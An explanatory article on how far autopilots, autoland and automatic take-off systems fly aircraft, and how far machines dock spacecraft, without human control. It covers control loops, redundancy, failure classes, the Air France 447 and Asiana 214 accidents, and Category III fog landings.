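# How far machines can fly aircraft and dock spacecraft without a human at the controls

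## What a machine does when it flies, and what is left to people

In automatic flight, a machine steers an aircraft or spacecraft by measuring the vehicle's motion and moving its controls to correct it. The machine can hold an airliner at cruising height for hours, land it in fog, land a small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed, or steer a cargo spacecraft through the last few metres into a space station's docking port. Pilots and ground controllers still take part in most of these operations, but their share of the work varies widely between tasks, even within one flight.

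The American inventor Elmer Sperry's company developed the first autopilot in 1912. It linked gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep their direction while the aircraft turns around them, to the elevators and rudder to keep the aircraft level on a compass course. Sperry's son Lawrence demonstrated it in Paris in 1914, holding his hands in view away from the controls. Automatic landing took much longer. Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit worked on it through the 1950s, and in 1965 a Trident airliner made an automatic touchdown with passengers aboard. Neil Armstrong and Dave Scott made the first docking in orbit by hand, joining their Gemini capsule to an uncrewed target on 16 March 1966, and the Soviet craft Cosmos 186 and 188 made the first automatic docking on 30 October 1967, according to *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft*.

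### Navigation, guidance and control

All these machines run the same loop. Navigation determines where the vehicle is, guidance determines the path and the correction needed to return to it, and control makes that correction with the surfaces, engines or thrusters. The sensors then measure the vehicle's response, and the loop repeats many times a second.

An autopilot holding altitude is about the simplest case. Suppose the pilot has selected 10,000 feet and a gust has pushed the aircraft down to 9,940. Sensors measure the outside air pressure and a computer converts it into an altitude, which is the navigation step. The error is 60 feet. A basic guidance rule sets a climb rate in proportion to the error:

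*commanded climb rate = K × (selected altitude − measured altitude)*

If K is, for illustration, 5 feet per minute for every foot of error, the command is a climb of 300 feet per minute. The control step then tilts the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail, to raise the nose until the aircraft climbs at that rate. At 9,980 feet the command has dropped to 100 feet per minute, and at 10,000 it is zero. If the aircraft follows its commands promptly, the error shrinks by about 63 per cent every twelve seconds and the aircraft levels off gently at the selected height. A larger K would shrink the error faster, but a real aircraft takes time to respond, and if K were too large it would overshoot 10,000 feet and oscillate above and below that height.

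Under this rule, an autopilot that sets its climb relative to the surrounding air will settle 20 feet below its target altitude when that air is sinking at 100 feet per minute. At that height, the commanded climb exactly cancels the sink. Designers correct this by adding a term to the command that keeps growing for as long as any error remains.

A spacecraft runs the same loop with thrusters, and without air to slow it down. A short firing changes its speed, and the new speed persists until another firing cancels it. If the thrust depended only on the distance still to go, the craft would sweep through its aiming point and swing back and forth across it, so the command has to take account of the closing speed as well. (Orbital motion also bends the path.)

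The control loop can correct only the error it measures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* defines "flight technical error" as the gap between where the instruments place the aircraft and where the guidance has commanded it to be. The term excludes blunders such as entering the wrong waypoint, which can be far larger. An autopilot with a faulty altimeter, or with the wrong altitude dialled in, will steadily hold the wrong height, so smooth, precise flying is poor evidence that the aircraft is in the right place.

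### Automatic, autonomous, and the person's part

An automatic system carries out a task by fixed rules while a person supervises or stands by. Altitude hold is automatic, and it will keep an aircraft at 10,000 feet even if there is a 12,000-foot mountain ahead. An autonomous system also chooses what to do when circumstances change, without waiting for a person. Equipment that picks an airport and flies toward it after the pilot has stopped responding is autonomous in this sense. An airliner's landing system is sophisticated but still automatic, because the crew has chosen the runway and decides whether to continue the landing. Engineers and manufacturers do not use the two words consistently, and many people call any vehicle autonomous if nobody is touching the controls.

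Describing the person's part is often more useful. A person may do the task, supervise the machine with the power to intervene, or have no part in it. The person and the machine can also divide the steps within the control loop. Many aircraft have a flight director, which displays guidance commands as bars or symbols. A pilot who follows these by hand does the control step, while the machine does the navigation and guidance. The FAA accordingly defines a flight guidance system as a means of manoeuvring the aircraft "either manually or automatically".

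Supervision is the hardest of these roles to define, because the supervisor does very little for a long time and then a great deal at once. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessment for large aeroplanes, covers designs that rely on the crew to deal with a fault. Manufacturers must check that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume the crew will respond as required. That is a generous assumption about a tired or distracted pilot, although the FAA also wants manufacturers to consider what follows if the crew does not respond as expected, and to change the tasks or the system if necessary.

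European regulators have recently built a whole scale around the human role, though only for systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, set out four levels:

- Level 0 covers the gathering and analysis of information with no link to decisions.
- At Level 1 the system assists a person.
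- At Level 2 it takes decisions or actions under human oversight.
- At Level 3, "advanced automation", it may operate with limited or no human intervention in real time.

Draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends to Level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Alongside the scale, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has the training, the alerts and the means to override the machine and recover. The scale does not cover ordinary autopilots, which contain no AI, but the warning applies to them too.

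The division of work between an airliner's pilots and its autopilot changes during a flight. Pilots normally taxi and take off by hand, engage the autopilot during the climb, and supervise it through the cruise and descent. In clear weather they usually land by hand. In fog the autopilot may land the aircraft and keep it on the runway centreline as it slows, and a pilot then takes over to steer it off the runway.

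A pilot and a machine can also share the work at the same moment. EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* (2022), the European design rules for flying in poor visibility, accepts some automatic landing systems without automatic throttle, provided the manufacturer shows that a pilot can manage the speed accurately and without excessive workload. The machine then steers while the pilot sets the thrust. Even for landings in the lowest visibility, EASA considers automatic brakes useful but does not require them, and it expects that the pilot will probably brake hard. Under the FAA's definition, an automatic go-around, in which the autopilot abandons the landing and climbs away, begins only when a pilot selects it.

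### One, two and three channels

A faulty computer can send a wrong command. In the worst case, which engineers call a hardover, it drives a control surface to its limit. The usual protection is redundancy, which the FAA defines as having more than one independent means of performing a function. The means need not be identical. Designers call each complete set of sensors and computing a channel.

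A single channel has nothing to check its output against. If it reads 10,400 feet when the aircraft is at 10,000, the autopilot will descend, and without a separate monitor only an alert pilot will notice. If a second channel reads 10,000, the disagreement reveals a fault but not which channel has it, so the safe response is to disconnect both. If a third reads 10,010, the faulty channel is obvious because the other two nearly agree. Engineers call this voting. One common method passes on the middle value, here 10,010, so that a wild reading does not reach the controls even before the system has identified the faulty channel. Healthy channels always differ a little, so designers have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Too tight a limit causes needless disconnections, and too loose a limit lets a slowly drifting sensor go undetected.

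We can calculate the benefit of each extra channel by assuming that every channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others.

| Channels | What ends automatic control | Approximate chance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| One | Its own failure, possibly unnoticed | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, compared | A failure of either | 2 in 10,000 |
| Three, voting | Failures of any two | 3 in 100 million |

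Adding a second control channel doubles the chance of losing automatic control, but it means a wrong command is noticed. The machine becomes much more likely to complete its task only when a third channel is added.

This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. If the three channels share a power supply or a programming mistake that has a one in a million chance of disabling them together, that shared failure is about thirty times more likely than the two separate failures in the table. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), the part of the European landing rules that deals with failures, likewise requires special precautions against redundant parts disengaging at the same moment. The Space Shuttle's designers guarded against a shared software error by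 running identical software on four flight computers and a separately written program on a fifth. Some aircraft manufacturers have used separate programming teams for the same reason, but the expense has made this less common.

Two terms describe what a landing system does after a fault. A system is fail-passive, in EASA's definition, if the failure causes no significant deviation in flight path or attitude and leaves the aircraft in trim, so that it does not pitch up or down when the autopilot disconnects. The system does not complete the landing, and the pilot has to take over. Two autopilots with automatic comparison are a typical arrangement. A system is fail-operational if the part that still works can complete the approach, the flare (the raising of the nose just before touchdown) and the landing. Three autopilots can do this because, if one fails, the outputs of the other two can still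 be compared. Two autopilots with separate monitors can also do it, because the faulty one can be detected and disconnected while the other completes the landing. The FAA's *AC 120-28A* (1971) already listed both fail-operational arrangements.

When a three-channel fail-operational system loses one channel, two remain, and EASA requires only that the system then behave as fail-passive. After a second fault, the pilot has to take control.

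The distinction matters most when there is no pilot to take over. A fail-passive system depends on someone who can fly the aircraft and has time to react. If no such person is aboard or controlling it remotely, a clean disconnection leaves the aircraft without control.

### How bad a failure is, and how rare it must be

How much redundancy a system needs depends on what would happen if it failed. The FAA sorts failure conditions on large aeroplanes into five classes and requires the worse ones to be rarer.

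| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
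| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A failure's severity class depends on the circumstances in which it occurs, including the phase of flight and the weather. An autopilot disconnecting with a clear warning may add a little work in cruise, but can be far more serious a few metres above a runway in fog.

The International Federation of Airworthiness, a body that promotes the safe design and upkeep of aircraft, explains how the one-in-a-billion figure was derived. The objective is less than one fatal accident caused by system failures in every 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft is assumed, as a round number, to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause such an accident. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. Because the figure applies to each failure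 condition separately, quoting it as the chance of a crash from any system failure understates the allowance by a factor of a hundred.

A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years logs 90 million hours. A catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that fleet. This roughly fits the FAA's verbal standard that nobody should expect the condition to occur in the whole life of the type. A hundred such conditions would produce about nine accidents.

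No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so the evidence has to come largely from analysis. The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. With a few narrow exceptions, it also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer believes that failure to be. A channel with no backup is therefore unacceptable wherever its failure would be catastrophic, even if it is calculated to fail only once in a billion hours.

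## Flying an airline route on autopilot and taking back control

An airliner's safety case relies on its two pilots to fly the aircraft if the autopilot disconnects after a fault. On a long flight, they may have flown by hand for only a few minutes by then, though they will have been busy giving the autopilot frequent instructions.

### From the gate to the final approach

At the gate, the pilots set up the flight management computer, which holds a database of airways, waypoints and runways. They enter or load the route, cruising altitude, aircraft weight and forecast winds, and check the route against the one air traffic control has cleared. The computer then calculates the flight path, speeds and fuel needed. The autopilot follows the path by moving the elevators and the ailerons, the hinged wing surfaces that bank the aircraft. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets the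 engine power. If the pilots enter a wrong but plausible value, the computer can accept it, and the autopilot and autothrottle can then act on the resulting error.

Pilots taxi by hand, following the ground controller's instructions and watching through the window, although Airbus has tested camera-guided taxiing. On the runway the autothrottle commonly sets take-off power. One pilot steers along the centreline and pulls the nose up when the other calls "rotate". If something fails while there is still room to stop, the captain decides whether to abandon the take-off. The crew can engage the autopilot within a few hundred feet of the ground, but many pilots fly by hand for longer.

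From then on the crew mostly controls the aircraft by choosing modes. A mode is the rule an autopilot or autothrottle is following, which determines what quantity it holds and where it gets the target value. For example, in one mode the autopilot follows the route stored in the flight management computer, while in heading mode it flies the compass direction a pilot has dialled into a panel below the windscreen. Short labels at the top of each pilot's main display show which modes are active.

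Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009, was an ordinary example of this work until its last few minutes. The final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, describes the crew changing radio frequencies, trying without success to set up a data link with the controllers in Dakar, and discussing whether the air was too warm for a climb. When the weather radar showed storms ahead, the pilots switched to heading mode and turned about 12 degrees left of the route. They chose a slower speed, turned on the engine de-icing and warned the cabin crew about turbulence. The pilots decided on the changes of course and speed, and the autopilot and autothrust carried them out.

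The flight management computer also calculates where the descent should begin, but the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude until a controller clears it lower and a pilot sets the new altitude. Near a busy airport, controllers often replace the stored path with spoken headings, altitudes and speeds. One pilot reads each instruction back and the pilot flying enters it. The crew also lowers the flaps and landing gear, whose drag helps the aircraft slow down while descending. A pilot usually disconnects the autopilot on final approach, unless fog requires an automatic landing.

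The share of flight time spent on autopilot depends heavily on the length of the flight. A 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General used a figure of about 90 per cent. If a pilot flies the first five minutes by hand and takes over again at 1,000 feet, about a minute and a half before touchdown, the autopilot flies 89 per cent of a one-hour flight and 99 per cent of a ten-hour one.

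### Automatic take-off

Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s, but pilots have continued to take off by hand. Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer, has now automated part of the take-off. On 30 November 2026 it announced that ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, had certified its Auto Takeoff System for the E195-E2, a jet with up to about 140 seats. According to *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff* (Charpentreau, 2026), ANAC first had to write a special condition because its performance rules assumed a pilot would raise the nose at a predetermined speed.

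The pilots line the aircraft up, arm the system and push the thrust levers to the take-off position. They remain responsible for keeping it on the centreline, with some automatic help from the rudder. At the right speed the software raises the nose, at first limiting the angle to keep the tail clear of the runway. After lift-off it pitches up further to climb, as FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system* explains. The pilot's hands stay on the control yoke, but pulling on it disengages the system. At 200 feet the normal autopilot and autothrottle take over, according to Prisco (2024), in *Automatic takeoffs are coming for passenger jets*.

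Embraer accurately calls the design "an automatic system, not an autonomous system". The company describes it as fail-passive, which means that after a single failure the pilot has to finish the manoeuvre by hand, close to the ground and possibly with little warning.

The commercial benefit comes from consistency. Pilots vary in when and how briskly they raise the nose. If a machine varies less, the aircraft needs less runway, or can carry more fuel or passengers from a short runway such as London City's. An Embraer engineer told Prisco that 1,000 automatic take-offs would be exactly the same, which cannot be literally true of a system that relies on sensors. AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System* reports that under the FAA's proposed rules, published in October, the system may lengthen the take-off distance by no more than 1 per cent with both engines running. After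 an engine failure, the distance in the flight manual must still be enough after allowing for sensor errors and system tolerances.

Public comment on that proposal closed on 27 November, and adopting it would not in itself approve the system. Embraer's applications to the FAA and EASA were still pending at the start of December, according to Up in the Sky's *Deze Embraer kan straks zelf opstijgen* (2026). In 2024 Embraer hoped to have the system in service by the end of 2025. Its November announcement gave neither a date nor a first airline, according to The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026). Avelo Airlines in the United States, which ordered 50 of the jets in September 2025, is a likely customer. AVweb's *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* lists the system among Avelo's reasons for the order and says deliveries were originally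 due to begin in the first half of 2027.

### Air France 447: losing the airspeed

An A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. On flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked the probes at about the same time, and voting among their readings cannot correct a shared failure like this.

The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, at night, in light turbulence. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep; it then loses much of its lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover.

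The less experienced copilot said "I have the controls", corrected a roll to the right and pulled the nose up. A stall warning briefly sounded twice. The airspeed on the left display had fallen from about 275 knots to 60. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds". The nose rose to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The less experienced copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

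Such a climb uses up speed quickly. If we ignore drag and engine thrust, *½v² + gh* stays constant, where *v* is the speed, *g* is gravity and *h* is the height. An aircraft flying at 240 metres per second slows to about 200 if it climbs 3,000 feet. Flight 447 lost more speed than that because the crew had just chosen a slower cruise speed and the engines were producing less thrust than level flight required.

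The left airspeed display was correct again after about half a minute. At 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full power and kept pulling the nose up. About fifteen seconds later all three displayed speeds were valid, at 185 knots, so the original fault had gone. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

The captain came back a little over a minute and a half after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was descending through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet per minute, with its nose still up and an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The stall warning had just stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, because the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed drops below 60 knots. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he appears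 to have responded by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it. The recording ends at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people aboard died.

At the start, the pilots needed to make only moderate corrections in roll. The BEA notes that even after the controls had changed mode, the aircraft would practically have held level flight with no input to raise or lower the nose. Neither copilot asked for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which called for suitable settings of pitch and thrust.

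The cockpit displays and alerts did little to lead the crew to it. Many failure messages appeared, but none indicated that the airspeeds disagreed. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director's guidance bars disappeared, then automatically returned in a different mode with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute. They therefore called for a slightly higher nose just as the aircraft was about to stall. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them. He may also have mistaken the shaking of the stall for a sign of flying too fast.

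Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. The BEA found that they too had generally dismissed the stall warning as irrelevant, and none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre. Those aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, so the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities considered the risk under control. The safety assessment had classed a loss of airspeed readings as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed the crew would steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure. The crew of flight 447 did neither, and failing to steady the aircraft made the problem harder to diagnose.

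### Asiana 214: a mode nobody noticed

The hand-back of control on flight 447 was loud. On Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 arriving at San Francisco from Seoul on 6 July 2013, the only sign of it was a changed label on a display, and none of the three pilots watching noticed. The modes involved differ in how they use the pitch of the nose and the thrust of the engines to control the aircraft.

| Mode | What the autopilot holds with the nose | What the engines do |
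|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed, with the autothrottle in speed mode | The chosen rate of climb or descent | Hold the chosen airspeed |
| Flight level change | The chosen airspeed | Add or reduce power to reach the chosen altitude |
| Autothrottle hold | No effect on the nose | Stay at the power the levers were left at |

The weather was clear, but the radio beam that gives vertical guidance to the runway was out of service. The trainee captain at the controls had 9,684 flying hours, but only 33.5 in the 777, and the pilot supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes their approach mode by mode, based on the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

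A controller asked for 180 knots. With flight level change active, the autopilot slowed the aircraft by raising the nose, which reduced the descent to 300 feet per minute and left the aircraft too high. The trainee switched to vertical speed mode but chose descent rates mostly too low to regain the path. Just over five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was still 450 feet too high. By then he had set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing.

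The pilot selected flight level change again, hoping to descend faster. The selected altitude was now above the aircraft, so thrust increased and the nose rose. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into hold, where it no longer controlled the airspeed, but he believed it was "always working".

If both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle could have returned to speed mode, as it does on the 777 when the autopilot is also off. Asiana pilots had an informal habit, not mentioned in the manuals, of switching both flight directors off and then one back on. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the crew operated both switches that morning, but the two were never off at the same moment.

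At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at its target speed of 137 knots and was only slightly high, but it was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700, with the engines at idle. The airline's rules required the pilots to abandon the approach. They continued, as crews do in about 97 per cent of such cases, according to industry figures that Lacagnina cites. The airspeed kept falling. When the instructor said "it's low", the trainee raised the nose further, which slowed the aircraft even more. The instructor increased power at about 90 feet, too late for the engines to respond. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died.

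In ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*, an NTSB investigator said that a working autothrottle would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* nevertheless gives the probable cause as the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of the airspeed. Its contributing factors include the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described inadequately. Both judgements are reasonable, since the mode logic could easily mislead pilots but the displays showed the falling airspeed the whole time.

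### Whether pilots who monitor keep their skills

Long-haul pilots get little practice in flying by hand. In the six months before the accident, the copilot at the controls of flight 447 had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings. Neither copilot had any in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and the NTSB concluded that the trainee, despite his experience, lacked critical flying skills.

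For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use in routine and unusual situations. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks, but a study of only 16 pilots cannot show whether the wandering was the cause.

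*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger study with less reassuring results, tested 126 airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand, using the basic instruments without flight director guidance. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The researchers did not assign pilots to long or short routes, so other differences between the fleets may explain part of the gap. The two studies also measured different things, and a pilot can satisfy an examiner while flying less accurately than a colleague who lands several times a week.

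Neither study reproduced the shock of flight 447, but *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman et al., 2017) came closer. Twenty airline pilots practised stall recovery in a moving simulator, then had to recover from both expected and unexpected stalls. They had more difficulty following the steps they had just practised when the stall surprised them. This supports the BEA's criticism of training in which pilots know that a stall is coming, and suggests that more routine hand-flying would solve only part of the problem.

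### Whether automation has made flying safer

Accidents like these have become rarer as cockpits have become more automated. Airbus's regular statistical analysis of airline accidents sorts jets into four generations, each with a lower rate of fatal accidents than the one before. The third generation introduced electronic displays and flight management systems, and its jets fly into the ground under control less often than earlier ones. The fourth added computer-run flight controls that stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits, and it has fewer losses of control than the third.

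Much else improved over the same decades, including engines, simulators, weather forecasting, and warnings of terrain and other traffic. Comparing two generations over the same years removes some of these influences, but airlines with newer aircraft may also have more money for training and maintenance. The A330 that crashed as flight 447 was a fourth-generation aircraft. A newer design can also add hazards. The 737 MAX had an automatic nose-down function that contributed to two crashes.

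These figures also provide little evidence about the safety of autopilot alone. All four generations have autopilots, so the figures compare better and worse automation. Pilots were aboard in every case, so the safety record reflects the crew and the machine together. When a pilot catches a wrong mode or calmly takes over after the autopilot disconnects, the flight usually counts as uneventful, and accident statistics don't show how often that happens.

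## Landing an airliner automatically in fog

Pilots who land by hand normally need to see the runway, or at least its lights, by the time they are about 200 feet above it. In thick fog they may see nothing until the wheels are almost on the ground. An autoland system can fly the approach, the touchdown and often the rollout without that view, while the crew uses the instruments to supervise it. The pilots can still take over, but in the last few seconds they have much less information than the crew of Asiana 214, who could see the runway throughout the approach.

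By a common estimate, airlines use autoland for about one landing in a hundred. Some of these are practice landings in good weather, which keep crews and equipment qualified.

### Early automatic landings

After the Second World War, fog thickened by coal smoke could close London's Heathrow airport for days, which was expensive for British airlines. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit found that the radio beams of the time were not accurate enough below about 200 feet. Its engineers instead laid mile-long cables along both sides of a runway and fitted aircraft with a detector that used the cables' signals to find the centreline. They also developed a radio altimeter, which measured height by bouncing radio waves off the ground and could detect differences of two feet. The unit demonstrated the whole system in July 1950 and had made more than 2,000 automatic landings by October 1958. Most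 airports had no room for the cables, but by the early 1960s better antennas had made the radio beams accurate enough to replace them.

British European Airways wanted the system for its new Trident, which had three voting autopilot channels. The switches that cut out a faulty channel also disconnected healthy ones until engineers built a little slack into them. The airline introduced automatic landing in stages. On some early passenger flights, the autopilot controlled only the flare, while a pilot kept the aircraft lined up with the runway.

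A Trident carrying passengers touched down automatically in 1965, seven years before the type was certified for landing in the lowest class of visibility. France's Caravelle reached that standard first, in December 1968. Autoland paid for itself mainly on routes where fog was frequent. By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. The long-range VC10 made only 3,500 before its operator cut back use of the system in 1974 to save money.

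### Following the beams

The instrument landing system (ILS) still guides most automatic landings, using two transmitters at the airport. The localizer, a row of antennas beyond the far end of the runway, shows whether an aircraft is left or right of the runway centerline. The glide slope antenna, beside the touchdown area, shows whether the aircraft is above or below the descent path, which usually slopes at 3 degrees.

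Each transmitter sends out a radio wave carrying two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz. On the localizer's centreline the two tones are equally strong. To the left of it, as the pilot sees it, the 90-hertz tone is stronger, and to the right the 150-hertz tone is. The receiver subtracts one from the other:

*deviation = depth of the 90-hertz tone − depth of the 150-hertz tone*

"Depth" here means how strongly the tone varies the radio wave that carries it. The receiver compares two parts of the same signal, so the reading stays the same when the whole signal weakens with distance. Close to the centreline, the reading is proportional to the aircraft's angle from it.

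The same angle corresponds to a smaller sideways error as the aircraft gets closer to the localizer. At Munich, where one localizer stands 1,000 metres beyond the end of a 4,000-metre runway, an error of a tenth of a degree puts the aircraft about 41 metres to one side at ten nautical miles out, but only 9 metres at the start of the runway. An autopilot that always banked equally hard for a given angle would overcorrect near the ground, so designers reduce the autopilot's response as the aircraft approaches.

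The crew tunes the ILS frequency and arms the approach mode. A controller usually directs the aircraft to meet the localizer at a shallow angle, and the autopilot turns to follow it when the deviation starts to shrink. The aircraft then normally meets the glide slope from below, and the autopilot lowers the nose to descend along it. At 137 knots on a 3-degree path, the aircraft descends about 12 feet per second.

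The FAA's current guidance for manufacturers allows less tracking error as the aircraft descends. Between 1,000 and 300 feet, the sideways error should stay within a third of full deflection on the cockpit's localizer display. Below 300 feet, it should stay within a sixth for 95 per cent of the time. Once the aircraft is established on the final path below 1,000 feet, the crew must not be able to change that path with the autopilot engaged, except by starting an automatic go-around. They can disconnect the autopilot at any time.

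During the descent, the system also checks its own channels against one another. An investigation report by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes how this works on a Boeing 777, which has three autopilot computers. The pilots' displays show "LAND 3" when the system can lose a channel and still land, and "LAND 2" when it has less redundancy. The automatic flare works only if one of these messages is showing.

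### The last 200 feet

A fail-operational landing system has enough redundant equipment to finish the landing if some of it fails below a set height, called the alert height. If any of that equipment fails above the alert height, the crew must abandon the approach. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) allows airlines to set the alert height at 200 feet or lower, though usually no lower than 50 feet.

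Continuing the landing after a failure is reasonable because the descent from 200 feet, including the flare, takes only about 20 seconds. If each of three channels fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that a particular channel fails during those 20 seconds is about 1 in 1.8 million, and the chance that two of the three fail independently is about 1 in a trillion. However, a channel might already have a hidden fault when the descent begins, and the FAA requires manufacturers to allow for that. Below alert height, the system has to withhold any alert that only reports the loss of its spare channel, since the crew should not act on it.

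At about 50 feet the radio altimeter triggers the flare. If the aircraft simply followed the glide slope it would hit the runway at about 12 feet per second, which is more than the 10 feet per second that the FAA uses as a reference for landing loads. A simple flare rule makes the rate of descent depend on height:

*rate of descent = 3 + 0.18 × height*

Here the height is in feet and the rate in feet per second. At 50 feet the rule gives 12 feet per second, the same as the descent rate on the glide slope, and at the ground it gives 3. The flare then lasts 7.7 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, but the 777 in the BFU's report took seven seconds to descend from 50 feet to the runway. Its automatic throttle is designed to reduce the engines to idle between 50 and 25 feet.

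If the altimeter reads 5 feet too low, the same rule starts the flare early and makes it too gentle, so at a ground speed of 130 knots the aircraft touches down about 340 feet further along the runway. The ground before the runway can cause a similar problem, because the altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below it. The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to examine landings over a 20-foot sea wall just before the runway, and on runways that slope or sit on a hilltop.

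In a crosswind, the aircraft has to point partly into the wind to stay on the centreline. At 137 knots, a 15-knot crosswind requires an angle of about 6 degrees. Touching down at that angle would put a sideways load on the landing gear, so just before touchdown the autopilot uses the rudder to align the nose with the runway. Many systems also lower the upwind wing to stop the aircraft drifting, as a pilot would.

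The 777's rollout mode takes over when the aircraft is less than 2 feet above the runway. The autopilot keeps following the localizer, steering with the rudder and the nosewheel. The rudder becomes less effective as the aircraft slows. A pilot can take over at a safe taxiing speed, about 30 knots, and look for the exit.

### What the pilots still need to see

Regulators classify approaches by how low the aircraft may descend before a pilot has to see something, and by the runway visual range. This is roughly how far along the runway a pilot can see its lights or markings, and instruments beside the runway measure it. The BFU quotes the limits that applied in Germany:

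| Category | Decision height | Lowest runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or higher | 550 metres |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 300 metres |
| IIIa | 50 to 100 feet | 200 metres |
| IIIb | Below 50 feet, or none | 75 metres |
| IIIc | None | No minimum |

At decision height, the pilot must climb away unless the required lights or markings are in view. A fail-passive system, which disconnects safely after a fault but cannot then complete the landing, normally needs a decision height of at least 50 feet. Alert height concerns only the condition of the equipment, so a crew using a fully fail-operational system may descend below it and land without seeing anything outside.

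The FAA no longer subdivides Category III by letter and now sets the minimum visibility according to what the landing and rollout systems can do after a fault. With a fail-passive landing system, the pilots need a visual range of at least 600 feet, or 175 metres. At that range they can confirm from 50 feet up that the aircraft is heading for the touchdown zone, but they can't see well enough to land without guidance, so they have to go around if the system fails. Under the FAA's design guidance, faults should force such a go-around from below 100 feet in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. A fail-operational system should fail completely below 200 feet in no more than 1 in 10 million approaches.

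In 2018, the FAA required at least 300 feet (75 metres) of visibility for landings with the most capable equipment. Pilots need that visibility to steer off the runway and taxi, though the landing system can work with less. Category IIIc, which has no minimum, would require a way to find the terminal without seeing the taxiway.

### Aircraft, crew, runway and control tower

A Category III landing requires a certified aircraft, a qualified crew and a suitable approach system at the airport, which the FAA compares to the legs of a three-legged stool. The least capable of the three sets the limit. If a crew is qualified to land with a visual range of 300 feet but the aircraft or the runway needs 600, the limit is 600 feet.

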